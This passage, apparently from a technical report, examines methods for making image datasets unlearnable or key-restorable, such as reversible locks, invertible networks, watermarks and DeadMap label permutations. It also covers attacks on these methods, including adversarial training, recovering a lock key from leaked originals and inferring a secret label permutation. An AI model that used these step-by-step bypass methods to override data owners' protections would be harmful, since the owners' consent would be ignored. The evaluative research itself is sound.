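The unauthorised accuracies given so far are only lower limits on what a trainer could achieve, because failed attempts can't show that a better one would also fail. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* proposes a protection called MI-UE, which makes a network's features for pictures of the same class more alike. When eight kinds of network, from a simple two-layer one to a vision transformer, were trained on protected CIFAR-10 pictures, none exceeded 17.82% accuracy. Yet ResNet-18 reached 86.18% when the trainer used AVA, a countermeasure based on diffusion models, compared with 89.15% for clean pictures treated the same way.

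The same paper contains a theorem that bounds the error on clean pictures from above. A protection can raise that bound without making the model any worse, so an owner needs a lower bound on the error, or equivalently an upper bound on accuracy.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, define the accuracy that the owner would like to bound. Let A(θ) be the accuracy on clean test pictures of a network with weights θ. The *true learnability* of a protected dataset is

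the maximum of A(θ) over all weights θ that a trainer might choose

If the trainer may use any method, this maximum does not depend on the protection, because the trainer could ignore the agency's files and copy the weights of a good bird classifier from elsewhere. Any guarantee therefore has to assume limits on what the trainer can do, and its value depends on how realistic those limits are.

### A certificate based on noisy weights

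Wang and colleagues restrict the trainer to networks that resemble a surrogate with random noise added to its weights. They train the surrogate, whose weights are written θ̂, on the protected pictures, then add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The q-quantile of the noisy copies' accuracy on clean pictures, written h_q(θ̂), is the smallest t such that a noisy copy's accuracy is at most t with probability at least q.

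A trainer's network may not be centred on the owner's surrogate, so the bound should also hold when the centre of the noise moves. Let v be a shift in the weights with length at most η. Wang and colleagues prove that

h_q(θ̂ + v) ≤ h_q̄(θ̂), where q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The right-hand side of the inequality is the *(q, η)-learnability* of the protected data. To allow for any shift up to η, the owner uses a higher quantile of the accuracies around the original centre.

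For example, suppose a network has a single weight, and its accuracy is 10% when the weight is below 2 and 90% otherwise. The surrogate's weight is 0 and σ = 1, so a noisy copy stays below 2 with probability 97.7%. For q = 0.9 and η = 0.7, the formula gives q̄ = 97.6%, and the certified accuracy is 10%. This is correct because, if the centre moves to 0.7, a noisy copy reaches 2 or more only 9.7% of the time. For η = 0.8, q̄ rises to 98.1% and the certified accuracy rises to 90%.

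But a trainer can set the weight to 2.5 and get 90% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the certificate for η = 0.7, which covers at least nine in ten random draws but doesn't cover a weight chosen for its accuracy.

For a real network, the owner can't calculate the quantile exactly and has to estimate it:

1. Train the surrogate on the protected pictures, with noise on its weights during training so that it tolerates noise later.
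2. Make 1,000 noisy copies and measure each one's accuracy on clean test pictures.
3. Sort the accuracies, find the one at quantile q̄, and move far enough up the list to be 99% confident that the true quantile is no higher.

With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, q̄ is about 99.4%. With the confidence margin added, the certified figure is at or next to the highest of the 1,000 accuracies. A much larger η would need a quantile that 1,000 copies cannot estimate. More noise allows a larger η, but it also damages the copies, so they may no longer include the accurate networks that worry the owner.

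### Provably unlearnable examples

Wang and colleagues also designed perturbations, called *provably unlearnable examples*, to lower the certified figure. These are error-minimising perturbations optimised while noise is added to the surrogate's weights. The owner minimises the average training loss over many noisy copies of the surrogate, so the perturbation has to be easy for networks with similar weights to use. Wang and colleagues used one perturbation per class because surrogates trained with a separate perturbation for each picture did not converge well. Generating the CIFAR-10 perturbations took about 40 hours on a graphics card.

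The table shows the certified figures for q = 0.9 and σ = 0.8, alongside the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks that Wang and colleagues trained normally. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 16/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Certified, η = 0.1 | Certified, η = 1 | Ordinary training, protected data | Ordinary training, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.10% | 13.72% | 10.62% | 94.90% |
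| CIFAR-100 | 1.11% | 1.52% | 2.62% | 70.78% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1.17% | 1.61% | 4.56% | 79.86% |

The certified figures include small adjustments that make different methods easier to compare. Without its adjustment, the CIFAR-10 figure for η = 1 is 14.40%. The figures also apply to one fixed test set. An owner with 5,000 test pictures who wants the bound to cover new pictures has to add about 5 percentage points.

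On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ordinary training with the surrogate's own architecture and no special countermeasure gave higher accuracy than the certified upper limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows one draw in ten to exceed the limit and doesn't cover networks outside the certified set.

### What the certificate leaves out

Wang and colleagues argue that separately trained networks do fall within the certified set. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on the protected CIFAR-10 images and found that the standard deviation between corresponding weights was 0.01, far less than the noise.

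This argument works for each weight separately but not for all of them together. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise of 0.8 on each one moves the network a total distance of about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or roughly 2,650, and nearly all noisy copies lie close to that distance from the centre. Two of the trained networks would be only about 33 apart. A random draw is extremely unlikely to land that close to the centre, so the certificate mostly describes networks far more scrambled than any a trainer would produce.

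Such networks may have low accuracy regardless of what data the surrogate was trained on. Applying the same certification to a surrogate trained on clean images would show how much of the low accuracy comes from the noise alone.

The certificates also give little information about how protections compare in practice. Wang and colleagues certified three protections on CIFAR-10, using surrogates trained after the perturbations were finished. They then tested the same protections against countermeasures including Cutout, which blanks out random squares of each picture, and adversarial training with a radius of 8/255.

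| Protection | Certified, η = 1 | Cutout | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably unlearnable | 13.43% | 12.05% | 85.03% |
| Error-minimising | 14.33% | 14.42% | 85.06% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 13.65% | 57.69% | 10.45% |
| None (clean) | – | 95.18% | 84.97% |

The certified figures differ by at most one point, but the accuracies under countermeasures differ by up to 75 points. Adversarial training removes the effect of provably unlearnable examples entirely. An automatically chosen set of augmentations raised accuracy on them to 35.33%, and fine-tuning the trained model on a clean fifth of the data raised it to 72.37%.

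The certificate does not cover a different architecture such as a vision transformer, which shares no weights with ResNet-18. That may be why ViT-Tiny lost so little accuracy on these examples in the *SoK* comparison. In that review, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate may significantly underestimate what a trainer can achieve. They add that nobody knows how to make training end up in the certified set without controlling the training.

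### Raising the Bayes error

A limit that applied to every training algorithm would avoid these problems. The *Bayes error* is such a limit. It is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of pictures and labels:

Bayes error = average over pictures x of [1 − the probability of the most likely class given x]

The Bayes error is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Suppose a beak detector gives each photograph a score, and the classifier sees only that score. Herons and gulls are equally common, and their scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for herons and −1 for gulls. The best rule is to answer "heron" for any score above 0 and "gull" otherwise. This rule misclassifies the 15.9% of herons that score below 0 and the 15.9% of gulls that score above 0. The Bayes error is therefore 15.9%, and no classifier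 can do better with these scores.

The method that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025 perturbs pictures to raise this error. The owner has only a finite set of pictures, so the method estimates each class probability from a picture's neighbours:

probability of class c for a picture = its total similarity to the other pictures of class c ÷ its total similarity to all other pictures

Similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2w²), where w sets how far the neighbourhood extends. If a picture's total similarity is 0.9 to herons and 0.6 to gulls, the estimated probability of "heron" is 0.6, and the picture contributes 0.4 to the error. The estimated Bayes error is the average of these contributions. In a test with two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, the estimate was 0.1426 and the exact value was 0.1427.

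For photographs, the method measures distance between the features that a ResNet-18 extracts, since distances between raw pixels are not very informative. It then repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the estimated error, keeping each pixel's change within 8/255. This moves pictures of different classes closer together in the feature space. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

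Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, the estimate never falls below its starting value. They also prove that it approaches the true Bayes error as the number of pictures grows, but this convergence can be extremely slow with many features. Their bound contains the term 1/√(n × w^D) for n pictures and D features. With w = 0.5 and the 512 features that ResNet-18 usually produces, w^D is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so no real dataset is large enough to make the bound informative.

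### The altered data and the original task

The estimated Bayes error applies to the altered pictures, but the scraper wants to classify clean ones. In the beak example, suppose the owner shifts every published score by 0.5 towards the other species. The bell curves are then centred on +0.5 and −0.5, and the Bayes error of the published data is 30.9%. The best rule is still to answer "heron" above 0. A scraper who learns this rule from the altered scores will misclassify 30.9% of them but only 15.9% of clean scores, the same error rate as if the owner had changed nothing.

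Similarly, a Bayes error estimate of 0.2453 on CIFAR-10 does not limit a trainer to 75.5% accuracy on clean pictures. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave only 28.12%, so the perturbations evidently lower accuracy in some way that the Bayes error does not measure. Adversarial training gave 74.5%, which is close to 75.5%, but the theory does not predict this.

The Bayes error of the altered pictures themselves has probably not risen much either. People can still recognise a heron after a change of 8/255, so the picture still contains enough information to determine the label. The increase is in the estimated error of a classifier that uses only one network's features, and a trainer can learn different ones.

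### Mixing protected and clean data

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for trainers who also have clean pictures. It lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68% when they added protected pictures to a clean half of CIFAR-10. They prove that the estimate still cannot fall when the owner perturbs only part of the data.

A trainer can avoid that loss by discarding the protected half, which may not be hard to find. A scraper usually knows which website each file came from, so it can train once with the agency's photographs and once without them, then compare the results on clean pictures held back from training. A drop from 91% to 70% would be obvious. The more harm a protected batch does, the easier it is to identify this way, although the comparison is harder if protected pictures arrive in small numbers from many sources.

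As with Nightshade, the owner may be content if the scraper discards the pictures, but the scraper may instead clean them or use adversarial training on the mixture.

### Which result constrains an adaptive trainer?

Only the certificate of Wang and colleagues limits accuracy on clean pictures, which is what the owner cares about. It holds only if the trainer uses the surrogate's architecture and ends up with weights that behave like a random draw around a centre within η of the surrogate. Even then, up to one draw in ten may exceed the limit. An adaptive trainer chooses weights for their accuracy instead of drawing them at random, so the certificate doesn't constrain them. The Bayes error limits accuracy for every training algorithm, but only on the altered pictures, and the method guarantees only that an estimate of this error will not fall.

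A more general guarantee favours the trainer. Each clean picture differs from its protected version by at most ε. Adversarial training with radius ε minimises the highest loss within that distance of the protected picture, and the clean picture is one of the points it has to cover. Therefore

loss on the clean picture ≤ highest loss within ε of the protected picture

A trainer who makes the right-hand side of the inequality small for most of the protected pictures is guaranteed a model that works on most of the clean originals, without having seen them. The inequality doesn't guarantee that training will make the right-hand side small, which is difficult on large, varied collections. Training largely succeeds at this on CIFAR-10, where *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports adversarial training at 8/255 against ten protections, including several designed to resist it. Accuracy was between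 70.56% and 85.99%, compared with 85.10% on clean data.

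## Reversible perturbations: releasing a dataset that a key restores

If a perturbation is reversible, the bird agency can publish one protected collection for everyone and give its licensed laboratory a key to restore the photographs, instead of a second, clean copy of each one.

Learnability Lock, which Peng and Chen published in 2022, uses one invertible transformation per class. The heron key undoes the change on every heron photograph, including those the agency adds later. The laboratory uses each photograph's published label to choose the right key.

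### The linear lock

Let x be one pixel value of a clean picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The linear lock replaces it with

x′ = w × x + b

Each class has its own w and b for every pixel position and colour channel. For a whole picture, the formula is x′ = w ⊙ x + b, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The owner keeps w between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2, and b between −ε/2 and ε/2. Because x is at most 1, the two parts together never change a pixel value by more than ε. A key holder reverses the change by calculating

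x = (x′ − b) ÷ w

Suppose w = 1.01 and b = 0.012 at one position in the heron photographs. A clean value of 0.50 becomes 1.01 × 0.50 + 0.012 = 0.517. With the key, the laboratory recovers (0.517 − 0.012) ÷ 1.01 = 0.50. A darker pixel of 0.20 at the same position becomes 0.214, a change of 0.014 instead of 0.017. The size of the change depends on the picture, although every heron photograph shares the same key.

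To find the values of w and b, the owner solves the same "min-min" problem as for error-minimising perturbations, but adjusts the transformations instead of separate pixel changes:

1. Set every w to 1 and every b to 0, which leaves the pictures unchanged.
2. Train a surrogate model on the locked pictures for a few batches.
3. Hold the surrogate's weights fixed and move each class's w and b in the direction that lowers the training loss. Cut back any value that exceeds its limit.
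4. Return to step 2 until the surrogate classifies the locked pictures almost perfectly.

The key for CIFAR-10 consists of 61,440 numbers, two for each of the 3,072 pixel values in each of ten classes. It takes up about 0.25 megabytes, compared with about 154 megabytes for the uncompressed training images. For a thousand classes of 224 by 224 pixel images, the key would grow to about 1.2 gigabytes.

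### The convolutional lock

Peng and Chen's second version changes each pixel according to its surroundings:

x′ = x + h(x)

Here h is a small convolutional network for each class, with its output kept within ±ε. No simple formula reverses this, because the key holder would need the clean picture x to calculate h(x). The solution is to make h vary slowly, so that if two pictures are a distance d apart, their outputs under h are at most L × d apart, for some L below 1. Two different clean pictures then can't produce the same locked picture, since their outputs under h would have to differ by as much as the pictures themselves.

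The same condition lets the key holder find x by repeated substitution, known as fixed-point iteration. The key holder starts with the locked picture as a first guess and repeats

next guess = x′ − h(current guess)

Each round multiplies the error by at most L. For a single pixel with h(x) = 0.02x, a clean value of 0.50 becomes 0.51, and successive guesses at the clean value are 0.51, 0.4998 and 0.500004. A real h mixes neighbouring pixels and may need more rounds. The key is the network's filter weights, whose number doesn't grow with picture size.

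### What the lock leaves to each party

Peng and Chen tested the linear lock on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, which reached 94.28% accuracy when trained on clean data, 15.62% on locked data and 95.59% on unlocked data. The authorised user therefore appears to lose no accuracy. The extra 1.31 points after unlocking probably come from ordinary variation between training runs, because unlocking cannot add information that the clean pictures lacked.

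Adversarial training on the locked data raised the unauthorised trainer's accuracy to 65.53%, which cut the gap with the authorised user from about 80 points to 30. A better training recipe might narrow it further, since adversarial training exceeded 70% accuracy against all ten protections in the later comparison described above.

Data augmentation was less effective. Wang and colleagues quote Peng and Chen's results for four kinds in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*. The most effective was mixup, which trains the model on weighted blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions. It raised accuracy to 43.88% against the linear lock and 36.97% against the convolutional one. Blanking out random squares gave 26.28% and 23.04%.

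Peng and Chen also found that the wrong key did not make the data learnable again. The formula shows why. If the owner locks a pixel with w₁ and b₁, and someone unlocks it with w₂ and b₂, the result is

(w₁ ÷ w₂) × x + (b₁ − b₂) ÷ w₂

This is still a class-specific pattern, and it can be larger than the original one. With w₂ = 0.99 and b₂ = −0.008, the locked value of 0.517 becomes 0.530, which is further from the clean 0.50. The test shows that a scraper can't use another lock's key, but it may be able to calculate the right one.

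### Working out the key from leaked originals

The agency may have published some of its photographs before it began locking them, or photographers may show the originals on their own websites. A scraper can match these to the locked versions by eye because they look almost the same. Using such pairs to recover the key is a *known-plaintext attack*. The derivation below is this report's own, not from Peng and Chen's paper, and needs only the formula for the linear lock.

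Suppose first that the files store exact values. At one position, two heron photographs have clean values x₁ and x₂ and locked values x₁′ and x₂′. Both pairs use the same w and b, so

x₁′ = w × x₁ + b

x₂′ = w × x₂ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other removes b. If x₁ and x₂ differ, then

w = (x₁′ − x₂′) ÷ (x₁ − x₂)

b = x₁′ − w × x₁

In the earlier example, 0.50 became 0.517 and 0.20 became 0.214. This gives w = 0.303 ÷ 0.30 = 1.01 and b = 0.517 − 0.505 = 0.012, which is the exact key. The same two photographs determine the key at every position where their clean values differ. Positions where the values agree, such as where both photographs show the same white sky, require a third photograph. Twenty suitable pairs could therefore unlock all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

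*Rounding.* Ordinary picture files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the owner has to round each locked value. On that scale, the key in the example is w = 1.01 and b = 3.06. A clean value of 128 becomes 132.34, stored as 132, and a clean value of 51 becomes 54.57, stored as 55. The scraper calculates

w = (132 − 55) ÷ (128 − 51) = 1.00

Rounding has completely hidden the multiplier. Each stored value can be off by half a level, so the error in w can be as large as 1 ÷ |x₁ − x₂|. For these two values, that is 0.013, almost the maximum difference between w and 1 under the lock.

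More pairs average out the error. If the scraper fits a straight line through n pairs by least squares, the typical error in w is about

0.29 ÷ (s × √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the clean values and 0.29 is the standard deviation of a rounding error. With s = 60, an error of 0.001 takes about 23 pairs per class.

Locked values above 255 or below 0 must be clipped to the nearest limit. In the example, every clean value from 249 to 255 becomes 255. The scraper can infer from a pair clipped at 255 only that the locked value would have been at least 255, which isn't enough to determine w and b. It therefore needs extra pairs for positions that are white or black in most of the leaked photographs. Clipping also prevents the laboratory from telling the seven clean values from 249 to 255 apart, even with the key. The key restores unclipped values to within one level.

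But the scraper doesn't need an exact key. The poor estimate from two pairs was w = 1 and b = 4, so the scraper would subtract 4 from every stored value. Wherever the lock did not clip, this leaves an error of at most 2 levels, whereas the lock changed values by 3 to 6. Even a single pair gives a similar correction. The remaining pattern is much weaker than the one the owner designed, but it would have to be tested to see whether it still works as a shortcut.

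The convolutional lock has no such formula for the key. A scraper could still train a network on the pairs to imitate the inverse, as *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did for protections whose workings it treated as unknown. *BridgePure* assumes that the protection is a public tool, as Glaze is. The attacker runs the tool on a few similar, unprotected pictures, which don't have to come from the protected collection. The attacker then uses the resulting pairs to train a diffusion model that starts from a protected picture, instead of random noise, and moves step by step towards the clean one. When there are few pairs, adding a little random noise to the protected pictures keeps the model from memorising them.

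In tests on nine protections, including error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut, BridgePure almost fully restored the accuracy of models trained on the cleaned pictures. A secret transformation is harder to attack this way, because outsiders can't run it on pictures of their choice and have to find leaked originals instead.

### Hiding the recovery data in the picture

The owner can avoid a shared class key by storing each picture's restoration instructions inside that picture. *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (2018) proposed this for adversarial examples meant to mislead models that are already trained. The owner computes an adversarial version of a photograph, then uses *reversible data hiding* to embed the difference between the two versions in the adversarial one. This technique stores extra bits through small, exactly reversible pixel changes.

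One classic form of reversible data hiding changes the difference between neighbouring pixels. Two pixels with values 102 and 100 have an average of 101 and a difference of 2. To store a 1, the method doubles the difference and adds the bit, which gives 5, so the new pixels are 104 and 99. Because 5 is odd, a reader knows the hidden bit is 1, and halves the remaining 4 to recover the original difference. The average, rounded down, is still 101, so the reader can recover 102 and 100.

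A picture has limited room for such bits. For a photograph of a giant panda with a strong perturbation, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation*, calculated that the difference would take 316,311 bits, while the picture could hold at most 114,986. They reduced the requirement to 105,966 bits by rearranging the original photograph until it resembled the adversarial one:

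1. Divide both pictures into small blocks and match blocks with a similar spread of pixel values.
2. Shift the average brightness of each original block to that of its partner.
3. Rotate the block by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, whichever gives the closest match.
4. Compress the list of matches, shifts and rotations, and hide it in the rearranged picture.

The hidden list describes block moves instead of pixel differences, so a stronger perturbation hardly lengthens it. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the rearranged images misled an already trained classifier 94.55% of the time, compared with 81.00% for the 2018 method. But Yin and colleagues describe no secret key, so anyone who knows the procedure can read the list and restore the original.

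Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Protect the Intellectual Property of Dataset against Unauthorized Use*, added a key and tested the method on training data. They encrypt the list with AES, a standard cipher, and write the result into the lowest bit of the pixel values. The key stays on a cloud platform, where authorised users send the protected pictures to be restored. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 86.21% accuracy with clean pictures, 38.23% with protected ones and 85.86% with restored ones. On ten classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures, the figures were 74.00%, 16.20% and 73.20%.

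A clean copy of one photograph helps a scraper much less here than with the linear lock. It may reveal how the owner rearranged that photograph, but every other photograph has its own list, and even someone who knows many messages and their encrypted versions can't recover the AES key. The weak point is the perturbation, which a scraper can try to remove without reading the list. Xue and colleagues tested no countermeasures, so 38.23% is a lower limit on the accuracy an unauthorised trainer can reach. It is already well above the 15.62% for the linear lock, even though their training recipe did worse on clean data.

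The hidden list is also fragile. If the agency's website recompresses the photographs as JPEG files, the lowest bits change and even the key holder can no longer decrypt the list. A linear lock survives recompression better, because the key still removes the pattern and leaves only the compression errors.

Restoration isn't quite exact either, because writing into the lowest bit overwrites the original bit. *RAEncoder* (Xing, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the picture quality of *Dataset authorization control*, the later journal version of the method. Its figures for CIFAR-10 correspond to a root-mean-square error of about 0.4 levels in restored pictures, which is negligible, but about 13 levels in protected ones. Limiting a perturbation to 8/255 keeps this error to at most 8 levels, so the protected pictures probably look noticeably worse than those in most of the earlier tests.

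### Invertible networks

A network can also learn to produce the protected picture and to reverse the process. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Invertible Image Dataset Protection*, split the data in each layer into two halves, A and B, and change one half at a time:

new A = A × e^s(B) + t(B)

new B = B × e^u(new A) + v(new A)

The functions s, t, u and v are small networks that don't have to be invertible themselves. To go backwards, the receiver starts with the second line, using the new A they already have to calculate u and v and recover B. They then use B to calculate s and t and recover A. For example, if A is 0.50, s(B) is 0 and t(B) is 0.03, the new A is 0.53. Once the receiver has B, they calculate t(B) as 0.03 again and subtract it from 0.53 to get 0.50.

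Chen and colleagues trained the network so that four pretrained classifiers would fail on its protected pictures but succeed on the restored ones. They also applied simulated compression, blur, noise, cropping and resizing to the protected pictures during training. As a side effect, authorised users could restore pictures even after someone had compressed or blurred them, which isn't possible with the hidden lists.

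They then simulated an unauthorised trainer who first cleans the pictures with ComDefend, a network designed to remove adversarial perturbations. The table gives the range of accuracies for three architectures.

| Dataset | Trained on protected pictures after cleaning | Trained on restored pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 47.3–59.1% | 96.7–97.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 52.6–59.7% | 93.5–95.5% |
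| CelebA-100 (faces) | 24.3–26.0% | 80.1–80.7% |

On two of the three datasets, training on cleaned pictures still reached about 49% to 63% of the authorised accuracy. The changes were also fairly large, at about 10 levels root-mean-square in the example pictures. The method has no separate key, so the network must stay secret. Anyone who obtains it can restore every picture, and an owner who wants to lock out a former licensee has to train a new network and protect the collection again.

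Authorised users can lose more accuracy when the generative network isn't exactly invertible. Wang and colleagues tested GEAA, an earlier method that uses one network to protect pictures and restores them only approximately. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 46.39% accuracy on the protected pictures and 81.63% on the restored ones, almost 13 points below its clean accuracy of 94.49%.

RAEncoder also generates its perturbation with a network, but it adds the same perturbation to every picture and so needs no class labels. The key is a fixed block of random numbers. An authorised user feeds it into the network and subtracts the resulting perturbation from each picture. At first, almost any other random numbers produced nearly the same perturbation, so anyone who had the network could use a wrong key about as well as the right one. Xing and colleagues fixed this with extra training that makes the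 network return an almost blank picture for wrong keys. Pictures that someone had tried to unlock with a wrong key still misled the target model 86.11% of the time.

Testing wrong keys does not show what an attacker could do with a leaked original. Subtracting one clean picture from its protected version reveals the perturbation used for the entire dataset, apart from any clipped pixels. Xing and colleagues also measured how often pretrained models misclassify protected pictures, which differs from the accuracy of a model trained on them. A pattern that is the same in every picture doesn't predict the label, so it can't act as a shortcut for a network trained from random weights.

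### When an authorised user leaks the pictures

In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, the owner embeds a watermark in every photograph before adding the perturbation, in case a licensee or a key thief leaks restored copies. The key removes the perturbation but leaves the watermark.

The perturbation is a single pattern per class, limited to 4/255, which authorised users subtract. Wang and colleagues aim to reduce the mutual information between the pictures and a surrogate's predictions. In practice, they minimise the entropy of the prediction for each picture, which rewards confident predictions. Because they train the surrogate with the correct labels, it will mostly be confident about the right class, so the perturbation is probably close to an error-minimising one.

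The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for four networks. The adversarial training figures are for radii of 2/255 and 4/255. A fifth network, VGG-19, scored exactly 10% in every adversarial training run, with both this method and error-minimising noise, which suggests that its training failed.

| Training data and method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
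| Clean | 94.49% | 84.86% | 87.42% | 94.46% |
| Restored with the key | 94.43% | 84.26% | 86.96% | 94.05% |
| Protected | 10.50% | 11.50% | 14.01% | 11.26% |
| Protected, JPEG quality 75 | 35.25% | 39.09% | 50.57% | 31.88% |
| Protected, adversarial training at 2/255 | 16.21% | 16.56% | 14.50% | 18.18% |
| Protected, adversarial training at 4/255 | 39.79% | 68.09% | 69.22% | 42.10% |

On CIFAR-10, the watermark lowers authorised users' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The protection is strong against ordinary training and remains effective against adversarial training at the smaller radius. At a radius of 4/255, which equals the owner's limit on the perturbation, GoogLeNet reaches 69.22% accuracy when trained on protected pictures, and an authorised user's advantage with the same network shrinks from 73 points to 18. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 reaches 8.96% when trained on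 protected pictures and 69.72% on restored ones, compared with 71.39% on clean ones.

As with other class-wise perturbations, anyone who has one restored photograph can subtract it from the released version to find the pattern for its whole class. The true original is less useful, because subtracting it leaves the watermark mixed in with the pattern. The watermark changes pixel values by a root-mean-square of about 3 levels on CIFAR-10, nearly as much as the perturbation's limit of 4, but by only about 1 level on the ImageNet pictures.

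The watermark is fairly reliable. On the ImageNet pictures, it carries a 64-bit message, and the bit error rate after JPEG compression is 0.16% with the perturbation present and 0.22% without it. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, which carry 32 bits, the rates are 2.03% and 1.29%. The owner checks a suspicious picture with two extractors, one trained for pictures with the perturbation and one for pictures without it, and accepts a match from either. The tests covered noise, filtering, compression and resizing, but not purification with a diffusion model, which might remove the watermark along with the perturbation.

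A match shows whose photograph it is, but not who leaked it. All licensees download the same public files and subtract the same patterns, so their restored copies are identical. To trace a leak, the agency would have to put a different message in each licensee's copy and deliver the copies separately, losing the convenience of a single public release. The owner also has to find the leaked photographs to check the watermark, which doesn't show whether someone trained a model on them.

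### What a watermark key unlocks

A key for a watermarked dataset may not restore the data. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a scenario in which a registered laboratory receives a secret key for self-driving car data and can then remove the poison. But the key that the paper analyses mathematically only lets authorised users detect the watermark, so that they know the data are poisoned and don't train on them by mistake.

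This key is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. Suppose each number is +1 or −1. At q chosen positions, the owner adds ε to the pixel value where the key number is +1 and subtracts ε where it is −1. The detector multiplies each pixel value by its key number and adds the results. The watermark raises this total by q × ε, and the detector flags the picture as poisoned if the total exceeds a set threshold.

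The paper proves that, for a randomly drawn key and a watermark added after the poison, a watermarked picture scores higher than an unmarked one with probability above 1 − 2ω if

q > √(2d × ln(1/ω)) ÷ ε

where d is the number of pixel values in a picture. For a probability of 90% with ε = 8/255, this requires more than 4,300 positions, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072. The guarantee becomes useful for larger pictures. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs about 30,300 of its 150,528 values.

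Detection works better on CIFAR-10 than the theorem guarantees. The table shows detection for error-minimising perturbations and ResNet-18, measured as the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. The owner either adds the watermark on top of the finished perturbation or reserves separate positions for it.

| Watermarked positions | Accuracy, added on top | Detection, added on top | Accuracy, separate positions | Detection, separate positions |
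|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.79% | – | 10.79% | – |
| 500 | 11.71% | 0.781 | 10.02% | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 11.37% | 0.950 | 9.42% | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 9.06% | 0.999 | 10.03% | 1.000 |
| 2,500 | 10.44% | 1.000 | 88.78% | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 9.99% | 1.000 | 91.79% | 1.000 |

Putting the watermark and the poison in separate positions makes the watermark easier to detect but leaves less room for the poison. When the watermark takes 3,000 positions, only 72 remain for the poison, and the data become learnable again. With wrong-class poisoning, accuracy had already risen to 21.87% when the watermark took 1,000 positions.

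In the scenario, the company's software removes the poison in a separate step. It checks the watermark and then, for example, adds the inverse of each picture's perturbation. Together, the perturbations are as large as the dataset, so they can't fit in a 128-bit key and the company has to supply them in some other form. If they come unencrypted with the software, a user without a valid key can bypass the check and subtract them.

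A short key would be enough if software could regenerate the perturbations from it. Error-minimising noise comes from a long optimisation on the clean pictures, but the random blocks and autoregressive noise described earlier come from random numbers, which a program can reproduce from a 128-bit seed.

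## Protected data that authorised users can train on directly

With a reversible perturbation, such as Peng and Chen's lock, the laboratory restores the clean photographs before training and could then leak them. Other methods never remove the perturbation, so the laboratory trains on the same altered photographs as the scraper. The laboratory's advantage comes from a secret label map or a particular network. Another method restricts the task that anyone can train a model for.

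### DeadMap: a secret permutation of the labels

DeadMap (March 2026) protects datasets that others will use to fine-tune pretrained networks. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* and other work found that ordinary unlearnable examples are weak in this setting. The owner chooses a secret *permutation* of the classes, which assigns each class to a different class, with no two assigned to the same one. The owner then perturbs the images so that their features match this permutation at several layers of a network. The published labels don't change, and people don't notice the perturbations.

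Suppose the agency pairs heron with gull, gull with tern, and tern with heron. The natural way to combine the two parts is to give each photograph the features of its partner species:

| Photograph shows | Planted features | Published label, used by the scraper | Remapped label, used by the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Gull | Heron | Gull |
| Gull | Tern | Gull | Tern |
| Tern | Heron | Tern | Heron |

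As with wrong-class poisoning, the scraper's network learns to label gulls as herons. The laboratory uses the key to replace every label with its partner before training, so its network learns to label gull features as "gull", which is also correct for clean photographs. The key is a permutation of the classes, which fits in 22 bits for ten classes and takes about a kilobyte for a thousand.

The laboratory is training on pictures of herons labelled "gull", so the planted features have to influence the model more than the visible bird does. In a similar relabelling test by Fowl and colleagues, accuracy stayed more than 15 points below that of clean data. Aligning several layers at once is presumably meant to close that gap. According to the DeadMap paper, performance degrades severely when a model is fine-tuned without the key, while key holders get close to the accuracy of the original dataset.

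### Working out the permutation from a few clean pictures

Ten classes have about 3.6 million permutations, but a scraper doesn't need to search through them. If the unauthorised network fails in an orderly way, its mistakes give the permutation away:

1. Fine-tune a network on the protected pictures with their published labels.
2. Run it on a few clean, correctly labelled pictures of each species.
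3. Note its most frequent answer for each species. If it calls most gulls "heron", then heron's secret partner is gull.
4. Remap the labels and train again, or simply translate the first network's answers.

Suppose the network gives the telltale answer for 60% of clean pictures and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining nine classes. With ten clean pictures of a species, the telltale answer is then the most frequent one about 97% of the time. The scraper would need a hundred labelled photographs in all, and could settle some doubtful cases because no two species share a partner. Owners can do little to prevent this because they cannot stop anyone from collecting similar unprotected pictures elsewhere, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

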